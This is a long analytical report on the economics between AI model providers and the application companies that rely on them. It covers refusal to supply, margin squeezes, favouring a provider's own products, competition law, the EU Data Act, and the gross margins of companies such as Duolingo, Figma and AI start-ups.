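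## When the supplier is also a competitor

A model provider that stops supplying an application company loses the profit it was making on that company's API use. If the provider sells a similar product itself, some of the company's users may move to it, and the profit on those users can make up for the loss. For each user of the application company, refusal pays when

d × M > A,

where A is the provider's monthly profit from supplying the model for that user, M is its monthly profit on a user of its own product, and d is the share of users who move to that product after the refusal. Suppose A is $8 and M is $30. If 20% of users move, the provider gains $6 per original user and loses $8, so refusal fails. If 40% move, it gains $12 and refusal pays. The break-even share is about 27%.

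### What rival providers change

The share d depends mostly on whether the application company can replace the model. Suppose a provider refuses to supply a company with 100 users. If no other model is good enough, the company closes, and perhaps half its users move to the provider's product. If the company can switch to another provider's model, it might lose only 20 users, 10 of them to the provider that refused.

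A provider can also give the company worse service or charge it more. The table assumes that either step would drive away 20 users, and that half of them would switch to the provider's own product.

| Provider's action | Change in API profit | Profit on users gained | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, and the company has no substitute | −$800 | $1,500 | +$700 |
| Refuses, and the company switches provider | −$800 | $300 | −$500 |
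| Gives worse service, and the company stays | −$160 | $300 | +$140 |
| Charges $2 more per user, and the company stays | $0 | $300 | +$300 |

Competition between providers therefore protects a customer better from an open refusal to supply it than from slow service or a higher price. But a customer that notices the worse treatment may take all its business elsewhere, which in this example would cost the provider $500. Worse service is then profitable for the provider only if the chance of losing the customer is below about 22%.

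A provider that is short of computing power also loses less by refusing. If it can sell the freed capacity to another customer at the same profit, A is close to zero and even a small d is enough. Anthropic was in roughly this position when it cut Windsurf's supply. OpenAI had less to gain from refusing Cursor, whose users could switch to Claude or Gemini without leaving the editor.

### How a margin squeeze works

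A provider can push customers out of the market while still supplying them. In a margin squeeze, the provider charges rivals so much for the model, or so little for its own product, that even an equally efficient rival can't match the product's price and cover its costs.

In the first section's example, a $20 coding subscription used an average of $17.20 of tokens a month. If the provider sells its own subscription for $20, a rival that matches that price and pays API prices has $2.80 left after paying for tokens. If support, servers and payment fees cost $4 per subscriber, the rival loses $1.20 a month on each one. If the provider's gross margin on API sales is 75%, the same tokens cost it only $4.30, so it earns $11.70 after paying the same $4 in other costs.

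The usual test is whether the provider's own product would make money if the provider had to pay the API price. Whether Anthropic's $200 Claude plan would pass depends on average use, and a small share of heavy users could make it fail. If 4% of subscribers each used $5,000 of tokens, the highest estimate of what the plan can supply, they alone would bring the average across all subscribers to $200.

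### Worse service for rivals

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a provider that supplies several rival applications but favours its own through quality of service, such as speed, rate limits and access to features. The provider first sets the price of access and the quality of service for its own application and for its rivals. The rivals then decide whether to enter the market, how much to invest and what to charge, and consumers choose among all the applications.

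The provider gives its own product better service when

α × m × s₀ × (1 − s₀ + s) > p × ρ × η / q.

The left side is what the provider gains by drawing users to its own product. There, α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model, m is the provider's margin on its own product, s₀ is that product's market share and s is each rival's share. The right side is the access revenue the provider loses when rivals don't enter. There, p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, q is the quality the rival receives and η measures how strongly entry responds to quality.

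Besanson's baseline sets p at 0.15 and both ρ and η at 0.5. Suppose also that α is 0.7, m is 0.4, q is 0.5, the provider has half the market and each rival has 5%. The left side is then 0.077 and the right side 0.075, so the provider gains slightly by favouring itself. If rivals can leave more easily, with η at 0.8, the top of Besanson's range, the right side rises to 0.12 and the provider no longer gains. A higher access price has the same effect, because each rival is then worth more as a customer.

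Of the 0.077 on the left side, however, the provider gets 0.070 from improving its own product and only 0.007 from making rivals' products worse. If an audit found that Claude Code gets faster answers than Cursor from the same model, that would prove unequal service but not an intent to harm rivals, because the formula predicts unequal service even from a provider with no such intent.

The result assumes there is only one provider. Besanson accepts that software for routing requests among several providers weakens the incentive to give rivals poor service, and argues that the model fits best where a product has been built around one AI model's particular features. The result depends just as much on the assumption that rivals pay a fixed fee for access, which means the provider loses revenue only when a rival leaves the market. Real providers charge per token and lose revenue as soon as a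 rival loses a user, which makes poor service less attractive than it is in the model.

Besanson applies the model to four companies and estimates a quality gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, of about 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer products. Anthropic's risk is higher in coding tools, though Besanson knew of no public evidence as of April 2026 that it had favoured Claude Code. The estimates should not carry much weight, because with the values given for Google, the formula cannot produce a gap above about 0.08, even before subtracting lost access revenue. The ranking is reasonable, but it does not come from the formula and seems to reflect Besanson's judgement of how much else each company owns.

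In one extension, a provider treats everyone equally until its customers have built their products around its model, then lowers quality until they are only just better off staying. In the other, the provider keeps its strongest model for itself and a few partners. Its advantage lasts as long as it withholds the model, because rivals can't make up the difference with better engineering. Besanson's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to about a dozen partners in April 2026. Anthropic had a safety reason, since the model was unusually strong at cyberattacks, and Besanson accepts that such a restriction can benefit the public. OpenAI's refusal to give Cursor new models had a similar effect on a single customer.

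*Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) describes other ways a provider's general-purpose agent can weaken specialised companies. The agent can take over a specialised tool's functions, choose other tools first, or help its maker learn which features people want and where their work goes wrong. Providers' standard business contracts rule out training on customers' data by default, but a provider can still observe which tools its agent uses. The paper's argument is conceptual, with no formal model, so it doesn't specify when any of this would be profitable. It does suggest that the safest customers are those with needs a general agent can't easily meet, such as an accountant's clients, who need a qualified person's signature and a record that will satisfy a regulator. In the opening formula, d is low for a product that serves such needs because few of its users could move.

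### A provider whose customers compete with each other

A provider can affect its customers' profits without selling a rival product. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies one provider and two competing application companies. The provider charges each company one fee to fine-tune a model on the company's data and another to run the finished model. The companies choose how much to spend improving their products and what to charge consumers.

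When computing becomes cheaper, consumers and the provider gain, but the application companies can end up with lower profits. For example, two companies might each earn $100, and either could take $30 of business from the other by fine-tuning its model. If fine-tuning costs $40, neither does it and both keep $100. If the cost falls to $20, each is better off fine-tuning, whatever the other does. Both pay the provider $20, the improvements cancel out, and each company is left with $80.

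In the model, policies that make companies compete harder on quality always help consumers and the provider, and always reduce the application companies' profits. Policies that strengthen price competition can raise those profits, because they make fine-tuning less rewarding and the companies may then spend less on it.

These conclusions depend on both companies buying from the same provider. A company with a second source could use it to resist a price increase, and one that fine-tunes open weights on rented chips, as Harvey does, pays the provider nothing. OpenAI has also closed its fine-tuning service to new users, so one of the model's two sources of revenue has become less important. The warning about falling costs still applies to application companies. If a cheaper model is available to every coding tool, competition may force all of them to pass the saving on to customers.

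### Why integration can lower prices

When a provider and an application company each add a markup, the customer pays both, which economists call double marginalisation. Suppose an application would attract 100,000 subscribers if it were free and would lose 1,000 for each dollar it charged, and that running the model costs $20 a month per subscriber. A company that owned both the model and the application would maximise its profit by charging $60.

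Now suppose the two companies are separate and each sets the price that earns it the most. The provider charges the application company $60 per subscriber, and the application company charges its customers $80.

| | One company | Two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Price to subscribers | $60 | $80 |
| Subscribers | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Provider's monthly profit | | $800,000 |
| Application company's monthly profit | | $400,000 |
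| Total monthly profit | $1,600,000 | $1,200,000 |

Integration lowers the price by a quarter and raises total profit by a third. A provider's low price for its own product can therefore benefit customers even when it hurts rivals, and competition authorities have to separate the two effects.

Two companies can get much of the benefit of a merger without merging. If the provider sold tokens at cost and charged a large fixed fee, the application company would choose the $60 price by itself. A contract that combines a minimum spend with lower token prices has part of the same effect. Either way, the benefit comes from removing a second markup, and Cursor had none when its gross margin was −23%. Double marginalisation is therefore a poor explanation for why it struggled against Claude Code.

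Integration also has a drawback, because the combined company may give up better models from other suppliers. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) weigh this loss against the gain in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In their analysis, a provider sets its fee and decides how much to disclose about its model. An application company then adapts the model for its users and learns how to adapt it more cheaply. Later a second provider enters the market, and the application company can stay or switch.

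If the customer learns little that is specific to the first model, the provider charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If the customer learns somewhat more, the provider keeps the fee high but discloses less, because its disclosures would also make a rival's model easier to adopt. If the customer learns a great deal, the provider cuts its introductory fee to encourage use, because the experience the customer gains keeps it from leaving.

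In the economic model, a merger removes the fee between the two companies but permanently ties the application to the first provider's AI model. When experience with a particular AI model is very valuable, the merger raises the companies' joint profit and also benefits consumers. When that experience is less valuable, the companies and consumers can both lose, because the merged company may miss out on a rival AI model that would be cheaper to adapt.

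The outcome depends on how much of that experience a customer loses by switching models. Xu and colleagues find that a provider has more trouble keeping a customer whose experience also works with other models. Several companies seem to be in that position. Intercom moved its main customer-service agent from GPT to Claude and then to its own model, and Harvey can reuse its training cases with each new open model. A merger doesn't necessarily end a company's choice of models. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor prompted OpenAI to try to leave, but Cursor still offers models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

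### What Anthropic's prospectus shows about its customers

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), gives some idea of how much it needs its customers. The prospectus describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This duty is wider than the profit maximisation assumed in the economic models, but it gives no customer a right to be supplied.

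About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Much of the company's revenue has no long-term commitment behind it, and many contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts contracted revenue that Anthropic had yet to earn at $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion.

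Kahn's first-half figures imply that Anthropic has a gross margin of 85%, so turning away a customer costs it 85 cents of gross profit for each dollar of lost revenue, unless it can resell the capacity.

Anthropic relied heavily on a few customers in 2025. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of that year's revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, or about $550 million apiece. Some investors had earlier guessed that Anthropic's two largest customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The guess is plausible but hard to reconcile with Cursor's sales. Cursor's annualised revenue rose from about $100 million early in 2025 to about $1.2 billion at the end, so it probably took in over $500 million during the year. To be one of the two customers, it would have had to spend roughly all of that on Claude.

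By 2026 Anthropic depended less on any one buyer. Sacra reports that no customer exceeded 10% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, although the five largest together made up about 25%. A threat by one of these five to leave now puts a smaller share of Anthropic's sales at risk than before, but a larger dollar amount. A quarter of $33.2 billion in revenue is about $8.3 billion, an average of $1.7 billion for each of the five.

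The evidence is mixed on whether customers would leave a supplier that competes with them. Sacra, citing Forbes, reports that Spellbook, which makes a contract-review tool for lawyers, responded to the entry of Anthropic's Claude for Legal into its market by moving much of its model spending to OpenAI. Companies also build their own models, though often to save money. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*, relays a report that Microsoft was replacing both suppliers' models with its own for that reason.

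Anthropic's existing customers as a group, however, spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%. Anthropic repeatedly launched competing products during that year, so the increase suggests that most customers put up with the competition. It doesn't show that application companies did, because the figure also covers banks, manufacturers and others that use Claude for their own work and have no reason to mind. A few departures like Spellbook's would barely change the figure.

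Anthropic's price cuts also suggest that it is not using its API prices to squeeze its customers. Anthropic estimated that the cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra. That is about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has been less generous with discounts. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that it takes a hard line with business customers who have used up the tokens they bought, and that OpenAI has tried to win them over with more flexible terms. An application company can use that rivalry to get a better price, as long as OpenAI's models suit its product.

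Sacra also reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of revenue over the nine months. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The commercial terms include the ban on using Claude to build competing products, but the estimate covers every kind of violation, so companies that compete with Anthropic may account for very little of it. Anthropic would still lose a lot of money if it strictly enforced all its rules.

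### Will the need for revenue make providers more aggressive?

Monasterio (2026), in *After Anthropic, AI’s low-calorie growth is over*, predicts that Anthropic's spending commitments will push it further into its customers' markets. The commitments had reached about $900.9 billion, almost all for computing, and Anthropic has to grow very quickly to pay for them. Monasterio runs Kalepa, an insurance AI company that says it has the kind of advantage a model provider can't copy, so Kalepa has a commercial interest in the prediction. But some evidence supports the prediction. In January 2026 Anthropic released 11 plugins for its office agent, Cowork, including one for legal work. Within days, software and financial companies had lost about $285 billion in market value, by Bloomberg's estimate, and shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, had fallen by as much as 18%.

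Anthropic's computing commitments give it a reason to sell more legal and financial tools, but they also make it more expensive to turn away the companies that sell such tools built on Claude, because Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not anyone uses the computing capacity. Hydari and Muzaffar mention that Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, CoCounsel, is integrated with Anthropic's products, so the two companies are partners as well as competitors.

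Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed a fall in its third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. If computing stays scarce, a provider paying such prices may prefer to use the capacity for its own subscribers, who bring in more than the API fee if the product is profitable. Application companies are therefore probably safest when their supplier has spare computing power.

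### What competition law would require

Competition law generally lets companies choose their customers, and exceptions apply mainly to companies with great market power. In the EU, a company with a market share of 50% or more is normally presumed dominant, and US courts usually look for a larger share before finding a monopoly. Besanson puts Anthropic's share of business API use at 32% in April 2026, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at 20%. A customer might argue that the relevant market is narrower, such as models good enough to run a coding agent, but the leading provider in that market has changed before and could change again.

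Under US law, a company rarely has a duty to supply a rival. In Aspen Skiing (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller competitor and would not sell it lift tickets even at full retail price. In Trinko (2004), the Court described Aspen Skiing as at or near the limit of liability. Windsurf's position in 2025 looks a little like the smaller competitor's, since it was an existing customer and said it had wanted to pay for the full capacity. But Anthropic was not a monopolist, and it had an ordinary business reason to ration because it was short of computing power.

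A US claim for margin squeeze would be even harder to win. The Supreme Court ruled in linkLine (2009) that a supplier with no duty to deal is not liable merely because the gap between its wholesale and retail prices is too small for rivals to compete. The customer would have to show that the retail price was predatory, meaning that it was below the supplier's own cost and the supplier had a realistic prospect of recovering the losses later. Comparing the price of a Claude plan with API prices would not prove that, because the test compares the plan's price with Anthropic's own cost.

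European law treats refusal to supply and margin squeeze as separate abuses with different tests. Under the Bronner judgment of 1998, a dominant company's refusal to supply is unlawful only if the input is indispensable, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company seeking the input, and the supplier has no objective justification. OpenAI's models were hardly indispensable to Cursor, which also had Claude, Gemini and Grok. In a margin squeeze case, the claimant must show that the dominant company's prices could exclude an equally efficient rival, but since TeliaSonera (2011) it need not prove that the input is indispensable.

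A 2025 judgment about Google's Android Auto may also help application companies. Google had declined to let another company's app for charging electric cars work with its system for car displays. The EU's Court of Justice held that the strict indispensability test does not apply when a dominant company has developed a platform for others to use. Providers build their APIs for others to use, so a dominant provider might find it harder to rely on Bronner. The claimant would still need to prove dominance, and the provider could defend itself on grounds of security or technical difficulty.

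Besanson proposes rules that would apply without proof of abuse in each case. Providers would have to give outside customers the same quality of service as their own products, explain how their assistants choose among tools, offer access on non-discriminatory terms and be open about who can use their strongest models. Equal-service rules would be easier to apply to speed and error rates than to price. The proposals' estimated benefit is tens of billions of dollars a year, though Besanson says this is very uncertain. A different kind of rule, mandatory disclosure, could raise prices. In Xu and colleagues' economic model, a provider forced to disclose everything that would help customers adapt its AI model may abandon a low fee because it no longer expects to keep those customers.

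### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers customers who want to change cloud provider. Under the text adopted in 2023, a provider may not require more than two months' notice of a switch. It must then help with the move, normally within 30 days, keep the service running in the meantime, and let the customer retrieve its data. From January 12, 2027, it may not charge for switching.

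These rules apply to services that give customers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources. That description seems to fit a model used through an API, although lawmakers wrote it with cloud storage and software in mind. The rules may be of little practical benefit to an application company, because it can already stop using a provider's model at any time and most of the cost of leaving comes from adapting its product to another model. The Act does not require providers to hand over trade secrets, so a company that has fine-tuned a proprietary model could probably retrieve its own training examples but not the fine-tuned model.

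As Constantin points out, the Act's switching rules do not cover a customer whose provider leaves. Another part of the Act, closer to Cursor's problem, presumes that a clause is unfair if one company imposed it on another and it lets the first company end the contract at unreasonably short notice, given how easily the other could find a comparable service. But this provision covers terms about access to and use of data, which are not the main subject of a contract for model access. It also protects only companies that had no chance to negotiate the clause, and Cursor had a custom contract.

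## How typical these cases are

Journalists wrote about Cursor, Harvey and Windsurf partly because something had gone wrong at each. A private company with a steady 60% gross margin has little reason to publish it, and nobody gains much by leaking it. Publicly traded companies are a fairer source because they must report good and bad results alike. Investment firms also survey start-ups about their margins. Both sources suggest that negative gross margins are unusual, although the surveys have serious weaknesses.

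### Duolingo

Duolingo's language-learning app has a feature called Video Call, in which learners practise speaking with an AI character. It originally came with an expensive subscription called Max. In February 2026 the company announced that it would move Video Call to its cheaper Super subscription, making the feature available to about ten times as many people. In Duolingo's *Form 8-K/A* (2026), its chief financial officer warned that wider access to AI features would reduce the company's gross margin to about 71% in the first quarter and 69% for the rest of the year.

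| Period | Forecast gross margin | Actual gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | 72.8% |
| 2025 | | 72.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 71% | 73.0% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 69%, later raised to 71% | 72.6% |

Duolingo (2025) blamed higher AI and hosting costs for a fall of 0.4 percentage points in its margin in the third quarter of 2025. It forecast a larger fall for early 2026, but the first-quarter margin rose. According to Duolingo's *Form 8-K* (2026), this was mainly because each use of AI had become cheaper.

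Part of the second-quarter result was temporary, because Duolingo was still rolling out its AI features. Subscription Insider attributes the result both to AI savings and to the measured pace of that rollout. Pulse 2.0 (2026) reports that most new Super subscribers had Video Call by then, but existing ones were still waiting for it. On its second-quarter earnings call, Duolingo (2026) forecast a third-quarter margin of 71% and raised its year-end forecast only from 69% to about 70%.

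Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said in November that a video call had initially cost about $0.30 and now cost well under $0.01, mainly because the company had switched to open-weight models. The cost per call had fallen more than thirtyfold, while the number of people with access was growing about tenfold. If each person makes as many calls as before, the total bill falls to a third or less. *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026) also reports that third-quarter profitability beat the company's expectations.

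Duolingo is passing on some of this saving. It plans to stop selling Max and move individual Max subscribers to a Super family plan at the same price, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). But cost still matters for free users. Von Ahn said in the summer that he would love to give Video Call to every user but didn't think the company could yet. If all 64.9 million daily users made one call a day at a full cent each, the calls would cost about $237 million a year, almost a fifth of the company's revenue.

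### Figma

Figma, which makes software for designing websites and apps, has lost more margin. Its gross margin fell from roughly 92% early in 2025 to 86% in the fourth quarter, and Fortune (2026) attributes the decline to the cost of running AI models. The margin was already 86% in the third quarter, according to Quartr's *Figma (FIG) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025).

Quartr also lists a gross margin of 69% for that quarter under standard US accounting rules (GAAP), while the 86% is an adjusted figure. Companies usually leave the cost of paying staff in shares out of adjusted figures, and Figma's stock market listing that summer probably made that cost unusually high. Comparing 92% with 69% would wrongly suggest that AI had reduced Figma's margin by 23 points, almost four times the real decline.

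Figma's gross profit has continued to grow more slowly than its revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue rose 48% from a year earlier to $370.1 million, while gross profit rose 40% (Figma, 2026). If the gross margin was 90% a year earlier, these growth rates imply that it fell to about 85% and that each additional dollar of revenue brought in only 75 cents of gross profit. Figma's shares fell about 16% after the results because investors were worried about AI costs, according to The Next Web's *Figma grew 48% and raised its outlook*.

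Figma's next quarter shows how a company can give customers more AI without necessarily spending more on it. Revenue rose 43% from a year earlier to $391.4 million, according to Williams's *Figma (NYSE:FIG) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.32 EPS* (2026). EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%* (2026) reports that Figma let customers use more AI at the same price while doubling the share of the work done by its own model. The effect on margin depends on how much cheaper the in-house model is and how much more AI customers use. Figma's chief financial officer was not sure that gross margin would ever return to its peak, according to KSL's *Figma CFO says design platform willing to put margins on the line*, but argued that the spending would attract users and help Figma compete with tools from OpenAI and Anthropic.

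Gross margin also leaves out some of what Figma spends on AI. During 2025 its adjusted free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell 28 points, from 41% of revenue to 13%, while its gross margin fell six points. The finance chief attributed the fourth-quarter decline in cash flow partly to continued investment in infrastructure and AI.

### Why established companies lose less

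An established company has other revenue to spread its model costs over. Suppose a share a of its revenue comes from an AI product with margin m₁, and the rest comes from older products with margin m₀. The company's overall margin is

(1 − a) × m₀ + a × m₁.

If a company gets 90% of its revenue from older products with an 80% margin and 10% from an AI product with a margin of −23%, the margin Cursor had one winter, its overall margin is still almost 70%. A reader of its accounts might never notice that the AI product loses money.

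Duolingo's case is slightly different because most of its subscribers were already paying for lessons that use little AI. According to Webull's *Duolingo (DUOL) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Duolingo's direct costs include tens of millions of dollars for AI and hosting. If those costs total $50 million a year, they are about 4% of revenue. Doubling them would lower the gross margin by four percentage points, close to the fall that Duolingo forecast in February. A 20% increase would lower it by less than one point.

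Established companies can also decide how quickly to expand their AI features. Duolingo could keep Video Call from most subscribers until it became cheap, because they were paying for the rest of the app. Cursor could hardly have withheld its agent from customers who had subscribed to use it.

Duolingo and Figma are only two companies, and both started with high margins. Their results show that a company can add AI to a profitable product without ruining its margin, but they are a poor guide to companies that sell little besides a model's output.

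### What surveys of start-ups show

ICONIQ, an investment firm, surveyed about 300 executives at companies building AI products in December 2025. Most of the companies were in the US and had less than $100 million in revenue. Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data* (2026) gives the results for all AI products and for application companies alone.

| Average gross margin | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (projected) |
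|---|---|---|---|
| All AI products | 41% | 45% | 52% |
| Application companies | 33% | 38% | 45% |

The second row is more relevant to companies that rent their models, although people usually quote the first. A 38% margin is less than half of what the best software start-ups earn, but it is far from a loss. It is also vulnerable to increases in model prices. If all the direct costs were model costs, a 20% increase would cut the margin by 12 points, to about 26%.

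Bessemer Venture Partners, another investor in start-ups, grouped AI companies by how they grow and found gross margins of about 25% in the fastest-growing group and about 60% in a steadier one. This suggests that reporters, who mostly write about the fastest growers, see an unusual part of the market. The low margins may also explain some of the growth, because a company that sells model use for little more than it costs will find customers quickly.

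Other answers to ICONIQ's survey suggest that few start-ups depend on one model. Companies used an average of 3.1 models, up from 2.8 a few months earlier. OpenAI was still the most common first choice, but Google had overtaken Anthropic for second place. A company can use three models from one supplier, so these numbers don't show how many could survive a cutoff like Windsurf's. About 37% of companies planned to change how they charge within a year, and another 40% were not sure, so pricing changes like Cursor's and GitHub's are probably common.

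Both sponsors invest in start-ups and benefit when other investors think well of those companies. That doesn't make the numbers false, and ICONIQ published margins that look poor next to those of ordinary software. But executives also reported their own companies' margins, and each could decide what to count as a direct cost.

Surveys leave out companies that have closed, which can raise the average margin. Suppose four companies have margins of 60%, 50%, 40% and −10%, an average of 35%. If the last one fails, the average of the survivors is 50%, although none of them has improved. In surveys that sample a new group each year, average margins can rise for this reason alone. If survivors are instead asked about earlier years, the averages for those years will be too high.

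An average that counts every company equally is also a poor guide to the largest ones. If nine companies each had $10 million in revenue and a 50% margin, and a tenth had $1 billion and a margin of −23%, the average margin would be 43%, but the ten together would lose 17 cents on each dollar of sales. Since ICONIQ surveyed mostly companies with less than $100 million in revenue, its averages could be accurate and still leave out most of the industry's losses.

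The 52% figure for 2026 needs the most caution because it is a projection that is easy to mistake for a result. Executives gave their projections in December 2025, before Harvey's customers began using its new agents heavily. Harvey's margin was about 50% at the start of 2026, so an executive there could have predicted 52% in good faith and been wrong by about 100 percentage points in June.

Founders' comments in 2026 were less optimistic. Riehl (2026), in *Ballooning AI costs have Canadian startups weighing alternatives*, reports a June panel in Ottawa at which the chief executive of Fellow, a local software company, said it paid Anthropic a seven-figure sum each year. Vanessa Galarneau, the finance chief of another start-up, Pluvo, expected providers to raise prices as they prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's next flagship did cost more than the last, but Anthropic cut the price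 of Fable by a fifth. Two of the panel's chief executives said they had switched models for promotions or credits, which suggests that some small companies can change suppliers fairly easily. However, five speakers are too few to generalize from, and a panel on building with AI is likely to attract companies that use a lot of it.

### Counting model costs as marketing

A company can also raise its gross margin by changing where it records its costs. The Information reported in spring 2026 that some start-ups record part of what they spend on running models as marketing, and gave Cursor as an example. The usual argument is that serving people on free plans or trials is a form of marketing, since they bring in no revenue and the company hopes they will subscribe.

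Suppose a company has $100 in revenue, spends $90 on models and has $50 in other expenses. Free users account for $30 of the model spending.

| | All model costs in gross margin | Free users' costs in marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 |
| Model costs counted as direct | $90 | $60 |
| **Gross margin** | **10%** | **40%** |
| Model costs counted as marketing | $0 | $30 |
| Other expenses | $50 | $50 |
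| **Overall loss** | **$40** | **$40** |

The 40% margin shows what the company earns on paying users, which is useful if the free plan is temporary. The 10% margin is a better guide if the company will always need free users to attract paying ones. To judge whether the $30 is worth spending, an investor needs to know how many free users subscribe. If each free user uses $3 of tokens and one in twenty subscribes, a new subscriber costs $60. If that subscriber brings in $5 of gross profit a month, the company earns the $60 back in a year.

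This argument applies only to users who don't pay. A company that also moved some of the cost of its heaviest subscribers into marketing would hide a cost that gross margin is supposed to show. At a margin of −23%, a company needs to move only 23 cents of cost per dollar of revenue to reach zero. Readers can therefore conclude little from a small positive margin unless the company explains how it accounts for free use.

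The choice also makes companies' margins hard to compare. Duolingo told investors to expect a lower gross margin because it was giving AI features to "all users", so it apparently counts free learners' use as a direct cost. A start-up with the same finances would report a higher margin if it recorded this use as marketing. Estimates of Anthropic's gross margin vary partly for the same reason.

The cost of AI that staff use is also normally left out of gross margin, because companies usually record it as a research or administrative expense. Duolingo spends about $10 million on AI for its own operations, on top of what it spends serving learners. Fellow's chief executive said half the company's team used Cursor and one developer could easily spend $2,000 a month on it. A company with a healthy gross margin can therefore still see its profits shrink when model prices rise.

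### Do early margins matter?

In an essay published shortly after GPT-5's release in August 2025, a16z argued that a company's current low margins are weak evidence about its future. Investors had also complained about low margins at Amazon, Netflix, Uber and DoorDash, and those who stayed away missed some of the most successful companies in the history of technology. The firm invests in AI application companies, so it has a financial interest in the argument, but it also gave specific reasons to expect margins to improve.

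One reason is that a small minority of subscribers cause most of the cost, so a company can limit their use without losing much revenue. In the first section's example, the margin on a $20 plan was 14% when 20% of subscribers ran sixty tasks a month. A cap of thirty tasks would raise it to 40%. Even if a quarter of the heavy users then cancelled, the company's gross profit would be almost three times what it was before the cap, because it had been losing money on those users.

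a16z also expected companies to send easy requests to cheaper models, earn more from business customers and build models of their own from data about how people use their products. No provider had a monopoly, it argued, and competition would continue to push prices down. It acknowledged that the newest models often cost more than earlier ones, and that low margins are sometimes fatal.

Critics reply that losses caused by customers' use of a product are different from ordinary start-up losses. A young company often loses money because it has to pay for offices, engineers and software before it has many customers. Growth solves that problem, because a company breaks even once

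number of subscribers = fixed costs / (price − cost of serving one subscriber).

A company with $1 million a month in fixed costs that charges $20 a month and spends $17.20 per subscriber on model costs needs about 357,000 subscribers to break even. If model costs fall to $10, it needs only 100,000. But if serving a subscriber costs more than $20, each new subscriber adds to the loss.

That is a good reply to the comparison with Amazon. Amazon sold goods for more than it paid for them, and its early losses came largely from expanding. Uber is a closer match, since it had to pay a driver for every ride and kept many fares artificially low. But Uber could later charge more because passengers had few cheaper alternatives, while Cursor's customers had a cheaper alternative from a company that supplied Cursor's models.

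The disagreement is about whether the cost of serving a subscriber will fall. a16z treats heavy use as a sign that customers value a product, and it probably is, but on a flat-rate plan heavy use also destroys the margin. Harvey found this even though its customers were businesses on annual contracts, the kind of customer a16z expected to bring higher margins.

Events since the essay have supported both sides. Cursor's revenue kept growing quickly after it moved to usage-based limits in 2025, so customers were not using it only because it was subsidized. Its margin turned positive, but this took more than half a year, and changes in its accounts may have helped. Harvey's margin recovered within about three months. A company can survive a negative margin if it can raise hundreds of millions of dollars while it fixes the problem. Most of the start-ups in ICONIQ's survey are much smaller and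 could not have survived losses like Harvey's for long.

A low margin is therefore most worrying when revenue per customer stays the same as use grows. An investor would learn more by comparing the cost of serving the same group of customers in their first and twelfth months than by looking at one quarter's gross margin. If that cost rises faster than what those customers pay, growth will not fix the low margin.

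### How much of the revenue goes to model providers

The Information put Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined share of AI start-ups' revenue at 89% in 2026. Their revenue includes subscriptions sold to the public and model access sold to banks, manufacturers and other businesses that build their own tools. None of that money comes from application companies such as Harvey, so the 89% figure does not measure how much of their revenue application companies pay to Anthropic and OpenAI.

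Adding companies' revenues together also counts some money twice. Suppose customers pay an application company $100, and it pays a provider $60 for tokens. Their combined revenue is $160, and the provider's share of that is 37.5%, even though it receives 60% of what customers paid. If the provider earns another $400 from its own subscribers, its share of combined revenue rises to 82%, although the application company is no worse off.

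The result also depends on which companies count as start-ups. Microsoft and Google also sell AI products, and including them would reduce the share. Cursor stopped being an independent start-up when SpaceX bought it, so leaving it out would increase the share even if no customer changed supplier.

ICONIQ's survey is a better guide to what application companies pay. At an average gross margin of 38%, direct costs take 62 cents of each dollar of revenue. Some of that pays for hosting and customer support, so model providers receive less than 62 cents unless companies also pay them from their marketing budgets.

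The 89% figure is more useful as a sign of how small the rest of the market is. If it held in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic alone had revenue of $17.0 billion, start-ups other than Anthropic and OpenAI would together have had at least $2.1 billion, and more once OpenAI's sales are counted. Cursor's annualised revenue of $4 billion in June comes to $1 billion a quarter. Cursor, whose margins are unusual, could therefore account for a large part of what customers spend on start-ups' AI applications, even if most such companies have never had a quarter like Cursor's.
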